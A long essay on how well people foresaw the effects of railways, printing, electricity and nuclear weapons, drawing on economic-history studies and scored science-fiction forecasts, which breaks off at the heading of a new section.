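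A few people predicted that railways would attract many passengers. On the Stockton and Darlington, horse-drawn coaches on the rails drew far more travellers than the road had. In October 1829 the Liverpool company held trials at Rainhill that proved locomotives could go fast. The following March the engineer George Buchanan, who had seen both the coaches and the trials, predicted that the public would trust the new trains enough to ride them. But most forecasters changed their minds only when they saw a working railway. In October 1830, promoters of a line from Edinburgh to Glasgow estimated its yearly passenger revenue at £17,600. By December, after seeing the first results from Liverpool, they had raised the estimate to £48,000. In 1838 they estimated £82,600, and in the year to June 1845 the line took £82,300.

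### Rockets, tunnels and the Atlantic

Popular histories of technology often quote people who said that railways could not work, and one of the best-known passages is genuine. In March 1825 the *Quarterly Review* printed an unsigned article by Sir John Barrow, a well-known promoter of exploration, who scoffed at passengers travelling at eighteen or twenty miles an hour. He wrote that the people of Woolwich would as soon let themselves "be fired off upon one of Congreve's ricochet rockets", though they might trust their property to such a machine. Odlyzko points out that much of the rest of the article was sensible. On passengers, Barrow made nearly the same mistake as the promoters he mocked.

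He had reason to think of the danger. At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, a locomotive ran down and killed William Huskisson, a member of Parliament for Liverpool, but passengers still came. Fyfe, in *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830*, finds that the public's response ranged from celebration to shocked apprehension.

Another famous prediction is attributed to Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, who supposedly warned that passengers on fast trains would die of asphyxia. This prediction should be dropped, because nobody seems to have produced a source for it from his lifetime. Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* repeats a version of the story involving tunnels. Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia* reports that there is no record of him holding this view, though it is a motoring quiz and not a scholarly source. The warning would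 also have been odd coming from Lardner, who in 1835 was advising investors that railways should depend mainly on passengers.

Lardner did doubt that steamships could cross the Atlantic, and two crossed it in 1838. Later writers embellished the story, and Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* quotes a version in which a steamer arrives just as the sceptic's book leaves the press. Odlyzko thinks that Lardner went wrong by using old figures for the efficiency of steam engines, because he then thought progress came in rare jumps. By 1841 Lardner was writing about continuous improvement, without admitting that he had changed his mind.

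### The traffic takers

By the 1830s promoters were hiring experts known as traffic takers, who estimated a railway's revenue from the traffic already on the roads. Stage-coach owners paid tax by route and by seat, so the Stamp Office in London knew how many people each coach could carry. The traffic taker assumed that coaches ran about 60 percent full. He doubled the number of passengers, because he expected a railway to attract new ones, and multiplied by the expected fare, usually about twopence a mile. He then added the revenue from goods already on the roads, without doubling it.

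Plenty of people ridiculed the doubling, but the method worked surprisingly well. The historian M. C. Reed compared the forecasts of six companies with their results, and Odlyzko adds them up:

| Six British railways | Forecast, 1836 | Result, 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of construction | £5,687,000 | £11,597,000 |
| Yearly revenue from passengers | £613,000 | £554,000 |
| Yearly revenue from goods | £433,000 | £287,000 |
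| Yearly working expenses | £461,000 | £320,000 |
| Yearly profit | £585,000 | £520,000 |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 revenue had come within 5 or 10 percent of the forecast, which he attributes to luck. The traffic takers had assumed that most people would travel from one end of a line to the other. Most made short trips instead, but so many more people travelled than expected that revenue was still close to the forecast. The serious error was underestimating the cost of construction, which halved the return.

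Railway directors preferred to talk about the number of passengers. "Traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations" became a stock phrase, but this was true only of passenger numbers, not of revenue. Many of the new travellers were poor. In the year to June 1846, about two fifths of passengers travelled third class or on other cheap tickets, and they supplied little more than a fifth of fare receipts.

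Lardner made the phrase sound scientific. Late in 1835 he told investors to expect a railway to carry twice as many passengers as the coaches had. Six months later he raised the figure to three times as many, and at a scientific meeting in Bristol in August 1836 he raised it to four. Others at the meeting objected that he had too little data. Seven days later the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway gave his figure to their shareholders in a printed report.

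### The Railway Mania

In the early 1840s, the railway lines begun in the 1830s were paying modest but steady dividends. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) treats the boom that produced them as a rare case of wild speculation that rewarded investors. Critics had called that boom madness, so people had some reason to ignore critics when the next boom began.

Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. In 1846 it allowed companies to raise roughly £130 million. Construction lagged behind authorisation, and spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the government's entire budget was about £50 million. That year, as Odlyzko notes elsewhere, there were about twice as many railway labourers as soldiers in the British Army. Nearly all the money came from individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

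Odlyzko argues that these investors could have discovered their mistake with a short calculation from published figures. A well-known statistical handbook estimated that coaches had carried passengers a total of 358 million miles in 1834. At 240 pence to the pound, the traffic takers' own method gives

358 million miles × 2 × 2 pence ÷ 240 ≈ £6 million a year

from passengers. Adding Scottish coaches raises the figure, and allowing for coach routes that no railway would serve brings it back down. For every £100 from passengers the railways were taking about £56 from goods, so goods might add £3 million, for a total of £9 million. But the forecasts for the individual lines added up to at least £24 million. Odlyzko suspects that rival companies had counted the same travellers. And to earn the 10 percent that shareholders expected, the industry would have needed at least £30 million a year by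 about 1850. In 1845 it had taken £6 million.

British railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, 60 percent more than Odlyzko's calculation gives. Trade and travel had kept growing, and the traffic takers' method left that growth out. An investor who did the calculation correctly would therefore have greatly underestimated revenue, but he would still have been right to sell.

The most prominent critics did not make this calculation. *The Times*, *The Economist* and the merchant and politician James Morrison mostly warned about the strain of construction, when companies would demand money from shareholders faster than shareholders could find it. When share prices began to fall, investors could therefore attribute the fall to a temporary shortage of cash. Lardner came closer in the *Edinburgh Review* of October 1846. Existing lines took in about £3,000 a mile each year and paid about 5 percent.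 To match that return, 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year and 153 million passengers instead of 34 million. Lardner remarked that this opened "many curious and interesting views" and then changed the subject. Among the British reviewers Odlyzko has read, only one may have noticed the point.

Odlyzko calls all this a collective hallucination. The arithmetic supports him, but it was harder then to know whom to trust. Lardner had been wrong about Atlantic steamships, and the fourfold rule was his own. J. R. McCulloch, the best-known British economist of the day, also predicted losses in 1846, but he had been predicting them since 1832 and had been wrong about the lines of the 1830s. Also in 1846, Morrison forecast that in twenty or thirty years railways might represent £560 million of capital and earn £28 million a year. Capital reached his figure in 1872 and profits did in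 1875. Yet he seems not to have noticed that shareholders were expecting profits on that scale by 1850.

Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, issued at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. Companies still finished many of the lines, since a small return was better than none, and Britain ended the decade with about three times the railway mileage it had in 1843. Investors did not stay cautious, and *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom that added about as much mileage again, with the help of opaque accounts and looser regulation.

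### Belgium, France and Britain

Belgium planned its main lines before building them. It had broken away from the Netherlands in 1830, and the Dutch still controlled the mouth of the Scheldt, the river that joins Antwerp to the sea. A law of May 1834 committed the state to build two lines that crossed at Mechelen, one from Antwerp through Brussels towards France and the other from Ostend through Liège towards Prussia. By 1843 trains ran from Antwerp to Cologne, bypassing Dutch waters. Belgium had a connected network on a single gauge within a decade and wasted little on rival lines. However, taxpayers carried the risk, and when the state later left other routes to private companies, it ended up buying most of them. The planners could also study nearly four years of results from the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, an advantage the British had lacked.

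France built its railways more slowly. Under a law of June 1842 the state chose the main routes, which mostly ran outwards from Paris, and paid for much of the land, the roadbed and the bridges. Private companies laid the track and ran the trains on leases, after which the lines would belong to the state. This system avoided much duplication, and Morrison and Lardner both admired it. But in 1850 France had fewer than 2,000 miles of railway open and Britain about 6,000, and for a long time travellers between French provincial towns often had to go through Paris. Some British observers were later glad not to have copied the French system. *The Railways of Scotland* (1890) contrasts the keen competition in England with the "sluggish monopolies of France or Germany".

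Parliament let promoters choose the routes and dealt with problems as they came up. An act of 1840 required companies to report accidents and let the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, appoint inspectors to examine new lines. In 1844 William Gladstone, then president of the Board, made new companies run at least one train a day that stopped at every station, with covered carriages and fares of no more than a penny a mile. This was probably the most useful thing any British minister did about railways in the period, since it let poor people travel.

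Gladstone's act also gave the state an option to buy any newly authorised line after 21 years, for 25 times the line's average yearly profit. In the 1860s a royal commission advised against doing so, and no government ever used the option, which the terms made unattractive. Buying the whole network on those terms would have cost around £700 million at 1875 profits. Under the French system, the lines would have passed to the state without any such payment. Britain nationalised its railways in 1948, under a different law.

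The economic historian Mark Casson has tried to measure what the lack of a plan cost. He designed a network of 13,000 miles that he thinks would have given the same service as the 20,000 miles Britain had in 1914, for about three quarters of the construction cost. Estimates from the time are similar. Samuel Laing, a former Board of Trade official who had become a railway chairman, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that about a quarter of the money had been wasted. The engineer Robert Stephenson, George's son, first put the waste at 14 to 18 percent and later at about 25 percent.

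Casson believes that Britain could have avoided most of this by continuing an experiment of 1844 and 1845, when a department of the Board of Trade had a larger part in planning new lines. Odlyzko (2016), in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*, accepts Casson's design but doubts that officials in 1845 would have drawn anything like it. Almost everybody then believed that railways depended on traffic between large cities, so they wanted direct lines that ran as straight as possible and bypassed the towns in between. Sir Robert Peel, prime minister in 1845, shared this view, and in 1847 he praised a new line that bypassed Birmingham for following a Roman general's route. But the average trip was about fifteen miles, and by the early 1850s experts generally regarded direct lines as expensive mistakes. The engineer John Hawkshaw said in 1852 that a government plan would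 have produced "rigid unbending straight lines".

Odlyzko seems right about the 1840s. A Belgian engineer, Henri-Guillaume Desart, had worked out how traffic between two towns depends on their populations and the distance between them, which was what a planner needed to know. But his work reached Britain only in mid-1846, when Parliament had already authorised thousands of miles of railway. The case for planning is better in later decades, as Odlyzko grants, because by then officials could have known what railways were used for.

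### Two gauges, and a line in China

George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, about the width of the colliery waggonways he knew. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway from London to Bristol, for speed and stability. He thought of the line as a separate system, with its own traffic to Bristol and the west. In 1838 Hawkshaw warned the company that railways would form a connected network, and criticised nearly everything non-standard about Brunel's design, but the directors backed Brunel.

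The two gauges met at Gloucester in 1844, and porters there had to move every package from one train to another. A royal commission held trials, and the broad-gauge engines did better. The commissioners still recommended the narrower gauge, since about 1,900 miles of line already used it and fewer than 300 used Brunel's broad gauge. An act of 1846 made the narrower gauge the rule for new passenger lines in Great Britain but allowed exceptions, and the Great Western went on laying broad-gauge track. The company converted the last of this track over a weekend in May 1892. Choosing a single gauge in the 1830s would have cost very little, but someone in authority would have had to believe in a national network when only scattered lines existed.

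Foreign merchants in Shanghai obtained land for a road to Woosung, at the mouth of the river, and in 1876 opened a small steam railway on it. Passengers liked it, but Chinese officials objected, chiefly because foreigners had built it on Chinese soil without permission. A train killed a man that August, which made the dispute worse. The government bought the line for 285,000 taels of silver, let it run until it had finished paying in October 1877, and then dismantled it. The rails and engines were sent to Taiwan, where most of the equipment rusted.

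The purchase protected Chinese sovereignty, at least for a while. But the government did not replace the line with a railway of its own, and when it went to war with Japan in 1894, China had fewer than 300 miles of track. After its defeat, it had to let foreign powers build thousands of miles, often on terms that gave them control.

### Clocks, managers and brakes

Hardly anyone who wrote about railways in the 1820s mentioned how they might affect timekeeping. Towns kept local time, and noon comes about ten minutes later in Bristol than in London, so British railway companies had to settle on a common time. The Great Western adopted London time in 1840, and most other British companies had done so by 1848. For some years, public clocks in several towns showed both local and London time. Parliament made Greenwich time the legal time of Great Britain in 1880, and American railway companies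 settled on a common time in 1883.

The large firm run by salaried managers was another surprise. A canal company could collect tolls and let owners run their own boats, but two trains on a single track could collide. After a collision on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts in October 1841, the directors divided the line into districts, with a written chain of responsibility from the conductors up to head office. The business historian Alfred Chandler later saw such companies as the first modern corporations. People invented these arrangements to deal with trains they already had, so it is not very surprising that Gray, Maclaren and List did not foresee them.

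People at the time predicted the railway's arrival well. By 1824 a newspaper editor could give good physical reasons to expect a steam network, and after 1830 anybody could go to Liverpool and see a steam railway running. Their predictions of its direct effects were much less consistent. Promoters first ignored passengers and then, once people were travelling by rail, expected far too much revenue from them. The growth that eventually justified much of the building came from an expansion of the whole economy that only a few people, including Morrison, had thought likely to continue.

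Remedies were often delayed. The Board of Trade's inspectors began investigating accidents in 1840 and spent decades recommending brakes that worked on every carriage and signals that kept trains a safe distance apart. Many companies thought these too expensive, and the inspectors could not compel them. In June 1889 the rear carriages of a Sunday school excursion ran backwards down a hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, and struck the train behind, killing about eighty people. Parliament made both measures compulsory within three months.

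## Statistical studies of what printing and railways changed

Economic historians can compare hundreds of places that had a new technology with places that did not, which nobody could do in 1500 or 1850. They have studied both the printing press and the railway this way, and they still disagree about how much either changed.

### Presses and the growth of cities

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for the effect of printing in the growth of cities, because we lack good income figures for most Renaissance towns but have rough population figures. More people died in towns than were born there, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants, which usually meant that its trade was doing well. Dittmar identified 205 European cities where printers had set up a press by 1500. Where population figures survive, he compared these cities' growth over the next century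 with that of cities without a press.

The press cities grew about 20 percentage points more. They were larger to begin with, and some were capitals or ports, so Dittmar adjusted for these and other differences. After the adjustment, a city with a press ended the century about 21 percent bigger than a similar city without one (a difference of 0.19 on a logarithmic scale). Between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have had much effect, the same cities had no clear growth advantage.

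But printers chose where to settle, and they may have been good at picking towns that were about to prosper. Economists address this problem with an instrumental variable, which here means something that affected whether a city got a press but had no other connection with its growth. Dittmar used distance from Mainz. The alloy for casting type was a trade secret, and the earliest known printed instructions date from 1540. Until 1500 nearly all the men who founded presses were Germans, most of whom had learned the craft from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. A town near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press, whatever its prospects.

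In Dittmar's data, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points and its growth in the sixteenth century by about 2 percent. If distance affected growth only through printing, the press must account for the whole of that 2 percent, and the effect of having one is

0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 0.5

on the same logarithmic scale. Without the rounding, Dittmar gets 0.58, or an extra 78 percentage points of growth.

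This is three times his first estimate. It would mean that printing accounted for 68 percent of all city growth in the century, compared with 18 percent under the first estimate. Dittmar suggests that the first method understates the effect because the presence of a press is a crude measure of how much people in a city used print. That may be right, but the second estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

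He thinks that printing helped cities mainly by teaching people to do business. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics book, was for youths who "look forward to mercantile pursuits", and printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals over the following decades. Books were heavy and vulnerable to damp, so they were cheapest in the cities that printed them. Contracts from the late 1500s added a fifth to the price for a journey of about 360 kilometres. If he is right, ports should have gained most from having presses. Ports with presses did grow far more than other ports, while inland cities with presses gained little. However, the comparison includes only 16 ports with presses, and it implies that printing roughly quadrupled their size relative to other ports, which is hard to believe.

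Other economic historians have found almost no effect of printing on the economy as a whole. Gregory Clark called it "unmeasurably small", because books were such a minor part of what people bought, and Mokyr also thought it small. These findings do not necessarily contradict Dittmar's, since a city with a press could have grown by drawing people away from a city without one, with little change in the total. Dittmar assumes that this did not happen on any significant scale and offers some evidence, but a comparison between cities cannot by itself show whether it did.

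### Presses and Protestantism

The economist Jared Rubin used distance from Mainz to study religion. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, recorded whether each city had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. At first sight the press seems to have worked against Luther, since cities with presses were slightly less likely to turn Protestant. Adjusting for size, location, bishops, universities and political status reverses the result, and using distance from Mainz makes the effect very large:

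| Year | Effect of a press on the chance of being Protestant, after adjustment | The same, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

Rubin explains the gap between the columns by noting that the Church was one of the printers' best early customers. Towns where it was strong attracted presses and also resisted the Reformation, which hides some of the effect of printing. Würzburg's bishop, for example, had recruited three printers in 1479, and the city stayed Catholic. The decline over time also fits the political history, because the early pamphlet campaign depended on printers, but whether a city remained Protestant depended more on its rulers.

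The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Rubin (2015), an earlier draft despite its date, gives 19 percentage points for 1560 within the Holy Roman Empire, less than half the later figure. The published version, Rubin (2014), claims only "at minimum 29 percentage points" by 1600. Dittmar's larger estimate depends on a link between distance from Mainz and city growth in the sixteenth century, but Rubin found no such link in his own sample. The two samples cover different cities, so both results may be correct, but it is worrying that the link disappears in a different set of cities.

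Zhao (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, and doubts that distance is a good instrument for either printing or Protestantism. Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other in language, trade and politics, so their distances from an arbitrary point will often correlate with whatever you are studying. Zhao simulated ideas that spread from several centres, or from none, and still frequently found a "significant" effect of distance from a single point.

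Most of her historical evidence concerns Wittenberg, which other economists have used as the starting point for Protestantism. Printers in Basel, near the edge of the Empire, had issued Luther's work by the end of 1517. When the same pamphlet appeared both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and farther away, the more distant printings came only about a month later on average.

This is strong evidence that distance was not a barrier to Luther's ideas, but weaker evidence that it was not a barrier to presses. Any printer with a copy of a pamphlet could reprint it, whereas a town without a printer had to wait for someone who knew how to cast type. Still, German printers were working in Rome by 1470, when many towns much closer to Mainz had no press. Dittmar tested his method by substituting five other cities for Mainz, and none gave a significant result. But some of those estimates were very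 imprecise, so the test is not very reassuring. It seems safest to rely on the adjusted comparisons, which suggest that printing moderately helped both city growth and Protestantism, and to treat the larger figures as possible.

### America without railroads

Historians of the United States long assumed that railroads had been indispensable to the country's growth. The economist Robert Fogel tested this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He asked what it would have cost to move the same goods in 1890 by the next best means available without railroads. The difference between that cost and the actual cost is called the social saving.

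He began with wheat, corn, beef and pork travelling from the great markets of the Midwest to the East and South. Boats charged less per mile than trains, so on freight rates alone the country would have saved $38 million by using water. Fogel then added what the rates left out:

| Extra cost of using water in 1890 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost or damaged | 6 |
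| Moving goods between boats and other transport | 16 |
| Additional haulage by wagon | 23 |
| Slow journeys and frozen canals | 48 |
| Canal building that taxpayers had paid for | 18 |
| **Social saving** | **73** |

The largest item is Fogel's estimate of what it would have cost merchants to hold bigger stocks in the East, which they would have needed because canals froze in winter and boats were slow. Even so, the total of $73 million was only 0.6 percent of the national product.

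Shorter trips from farms to local markets mattered more, because without railroads many farmers would have had to haul goods by wagon, which was extremely expensive. Fogel estimated this saving at $248 million, bringing the total for farm goods to $321 million, or 2.7 percent of the national product. He then assumed that, without railroads, Americans would have dug another 5,000 miles of canals and improved their roads, which lowered the figure to 1.8 percent. An economy growing at 4 percent a year makes up a loss of 2.7 percent in about eight months.

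Fogel's calculation covers farm goods, so it leaves out passengers and most of what factories shipped. In one way it overstates the loss from having no railways, because people facing higher charges would have shipped less or moved closer to water. But critics, including the economist Paul David, objected that it also leaves out gains that cheap transport made possible. For example, a factory that can sell to the whole country may grow large enough to cut its production costs, and a comparison of freight charges doesn't include that saving.

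### Market access

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to Fogel's question in 2016 with computers and digital maps. They worked out the cheapest route between every pair of American counties in 1870 and 1890, at 0.63 cents for each ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon. They then calculated each county's market access, which is high if a county can reach many people cheaply:

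market access of a county = sum, over all other counties, of population × (cost of trade)^−θ

The exponent θ, which they put at about 8, determines how quickly trade falls off as transport becomes more expensive.

Simply comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that did not is unreliable, because a new line in Iowa also changes the prospects of farmers in Ohio. Studies of printing face a similar problem. Donaldson and Hornbeck instead used each county's market access, which includes these effects because it depends on the entire rail network. They measured the benefit by the value of farmland, since land cannot move and buyers pay more for it when its location improves. A 1 percent rise in a county's market access raised the value of its farmland by about half a percent.

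Donaldson and Hornbeck then calculated that without railroads, American farmland would have lost 60 percent of its value, equivalent to losing 3.2 percent of the national product every year. Fogel's extra canals would have made up only about 13 percent of the loss. Their estimate is larger than Fogel's 2.7 percent because he priced the journeys that goods actually made, while they counted access to every market a farmer might have used. The two estimates for farming are still quite close, even though Donaldson and Hornbeck used a much better method and Fogel made his calculation largely by hand.

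Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg got a far larger number by studying factories. They estimate that without railroads, American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower. To see why, suppose a mill could turn another dollar's worth of labour and cotton into cloth worth $1.20, but does not expand because it cannot borrow or has too few customers. When a railroad arrives and the mill grows, the country gains 20 cents for every extra dollar the mill spends, in addition to any saving on freight. Fogel's method in effect assumes no such unused opportunities, but Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that there were many and that railroads helped factories take them.

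If the higher estimate is right, earlier economists missed most of what railroads did. But that estimate depends on how much more the extra output was worth than it cost, which we can judge only roughly from nineteenth-century census returns. Estimates for the same railroads in the same year therefore range from about 3 percent to about 25 percent, and much of the difference comes from what each economist assumed about the rest of the economy.

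### Waiting for electricity and steam

Some of the disagreement is about timing. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David asked why computers had not yet done more for productivity, and looked for an answer in the history of electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half.

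The old factories were the main obstacle. A single steam engine drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts, so owners built upwards and crowded the machines around the shafts. At first they just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up a light single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But few would demolish a sound factory to do this. David credits the change with roughly half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's stations opened.

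Steam had been slower still, with little effect on the British economy before 1830. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's explanation that the industries that first used steam were a small part of the economy. Computers brought larger gains sooner, so a diffusion lag of several decades is not inevitable. But anyone who had judged electricity by the factories of 1900 would have badly underestimated it.

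### Did British wages stand still?

Workers may wait even longer than factory owners to gain from new technology. In a 2009 article, Robert Allen compared output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for prices). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. After that, wages caught up. Allen called the period before 1840 "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester in the 1840s. He argued that new machinery greatly increased the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income until investment met that demand.

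This has become a common argument about AI. In August 2025 the commentator James Pethokoukis warned in the *Washington Post* that AI might bring a similar delay, and that this time policymakers might slow innovation instead of waiting it out. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that champions new technology, replied that December with *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, which calls the story "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". Part of the reply is abuse of Marx and Engels, and it credits Engels with the phrase "Engels's pause", which Allen coined, but it makes some serious points.

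One objection to Allen is that wages rose earlier than he thinks. ITIF quotes an article in the *Economic History Review*, without naming its authors, which found large material gains after 1820. It appears to be Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson's 1983 study. If so, it is weak evidence against Allen, because Charles Feinstein recalculated both earnings and prices in 1998 and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen's own work uses Feinstein's wages. Gregory Clark has since published a series in which wages rise sooner, but Allen has disputed its prices, so the question remains open.

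ITIF's claim that capitalists did not take the gains is better supported. It cites a study in *Oxford Economic Papers*, apparently by Crafts, which found that labour's share of national income changed little between 1820 and 1870. This can be consistent with stagnant wages, because a mill owner measures a wage by how much cloth he must sell to pay it, while a weaver measures it by how much bread it buys. Cloth became much cheaper and food did not, so wages could keep up with the value of what workers produced while buying them little more to eat.

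The gains to be shared were also smaller than people often suppose. According to ITIF, labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830. That would raise output per worker by at most about 27 percent over the sixty years, well below Allen's 46 percent. ITIF also blames poor harvests and debt from the Napoleonic Wars, much as Mokyr did in 1997.

These points cast more doubt on Allen's explanation of the pause than on the pause itself. If they are right, workers still waited a long time for gains, but mainly because the new technology was producing little extra for anybody. Averages also hide the people who lost most. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked eighteen hours a day and survived on collapsing wages, long after factory production had begun to make cloth cheap. In his account, technology raised wages more reliably later in the century,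 when it created more new kinds of work.

### How large is a jump?

The studies so far measure a technology's effects on society. AI Impacts mostly measures performance, and gives the size of each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose that a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine now takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken a century, but five years have passed anyway, so the jump is

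(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least a hundred years. It found ten events that clearly produced one.

Applying the word "clearly" takes a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that a researcher chose the shape of the earlier trend, usually a straight line or steady percentage growth, and then decided whether the new point really broke with it. The choice of curve can decide the result. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows up to eleven jumps of more than ten years on the usual assumptions, but none if the fitted curve steepens faster. The researchers also found more cases as they searched. In 2017 Katja Grace, who led the project, told an interviewer that nuclear weapons were the only jump of substantially more than a century they could find (Davey 2017, *Using History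 to Chart the Future of AI*).

Nuclear weapons are still the leading case. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. In the interview, Grace measured this jump in years of earlier progress. The power of explosives had doubled less than twice in the previous 1,100 years, so a doubling took at least 550 years. The first nuclear weapons brought more than eleven doublings at once, or about 6,000 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts later raised the figure to about 7,000.

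The jump almost disappears if we measure explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement on that measure, though on weak evidence. A forum post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, likewise puts the manufacturing cost of early bombs close to that of conventional explosives of the same power. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the explosive power one aircraft could carry, but they may not have made that power much cheaper.

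Printing looks less dramatic by this method than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts found that book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. Production made two large jumps after the invention, but the figures are fifty or a hundred years apart, so they cannot show how sudden the change was. Book prices fell steeply, but AI Impacts does not call this a jump because the earlier price trend is too unclear.

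### What people at the time could have known

Even with census returns and computers, economists have estimated the contribution of American railroads at both 3 percent and a quarter of the economy. A politician in 1840 and his critics could hardly have known which figure was closer to the truth. People in 1500 could hardly have known whether printing would make Europe richer, either.

Some effects are even harder to foresee because they pass through a second technology. In *A time to print, a time to reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini estimate that towns that adopted public mechanical clocks early were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, perhaps because both machines needed similar skills. The press in turn helped the Reformation. In a 2019 draft, Boerner and colleagues call these consequences "unforeseeable". They did not search for forecasts, but the town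 councils that ordered clocks in the fourteenth century probably did not worry that this would affect the unity of the Church.

Nuclear weapons were hard to foresee for a different reason. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* reports that even physicists did not generally think such weapons possible a few years before their use. Once physicists took the idea seriously, they could roughly calculate a bomb's power, but nobody could calculate the social effects of a press or a railway.

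People at the time sometimes knew things that historians now dispute. Historians disagree about British wages partly because records have disappeared, but a weaver in 1830 knew better than Feinstein or Allen what he earned and what he paid for bread. He could not know the national average, or whether it would rise in his children's lifetime. Local effects were often easy to work out in advance. At Donaldson and Hornbeck's rates, a farmer forty miles from the nearest market paid $9.24 to send a ton of wheat there by wagon, and would pay about 25 cents by rail. He could decide whether to plant more wheat without knowing how railroads would affect the national product, but a government deciding how many lines to pay for had to consider that effect.

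## Scored forecasts: how past predictions of technology turned out

Unlike the railway promoters, most people who predict technology have never had to put figures in their forecasts. Until the 1970s, few researchers checked how accurate these forecasts were. Researchers who have since scored old predictions report success rates from 3 percent to 100 percent. The forecasters differed in skill, but much of this range comes from which forecasters the researchers chose and how strictly they scored them.

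### Three science fiction writers

In June 2022, Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* examined a common objection to forecasts about advanced AI, that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, because he helped to run Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He wanted to test forecasters who had not become famous for being right, so he searched for the "Big Three" of science fiction, a phrase he vaguely remembered, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

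Arb, a research firm, did the marking. Its researchers gathered 475 files of the three men's nonfiction, about a third of the total, and ignored the novels. They pulled out every prediction they could find that had to do with technology and worked with contractors to mark each one as clearly right, clearly wrong, or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Most of the predictions had no date, so the researchers generally assumed the average time span of the same author's dated ones. These are the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead:

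| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the more generous percentages. Asimov impressed him most, having predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Only one of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions with a clear result was right, and some of his easier successes were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

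Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls the record "fine". He adds that the three men mostly made offhand guesses, whereas people who now forecast AI survey hundreds of researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports and practise estimating probabilities. He argues that even if modern forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, they are good enough to take seriously.

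That last step is reasonable, since preparing for something enormous doesn't require certainty that it will happen. But a success rate of about half across telephones, rockets and Mars landings doesn't mean that any particular prediction has a one-in-two chance of coming true. A claim that AI will transform the world is much more dramatic than nearly anything Asimov got right. The choice of writers may also have been less neutral than it looks, because science fiction probably stays famous more easily when its picture of the future hasn't come to look ridiculous.

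### A stricter marker

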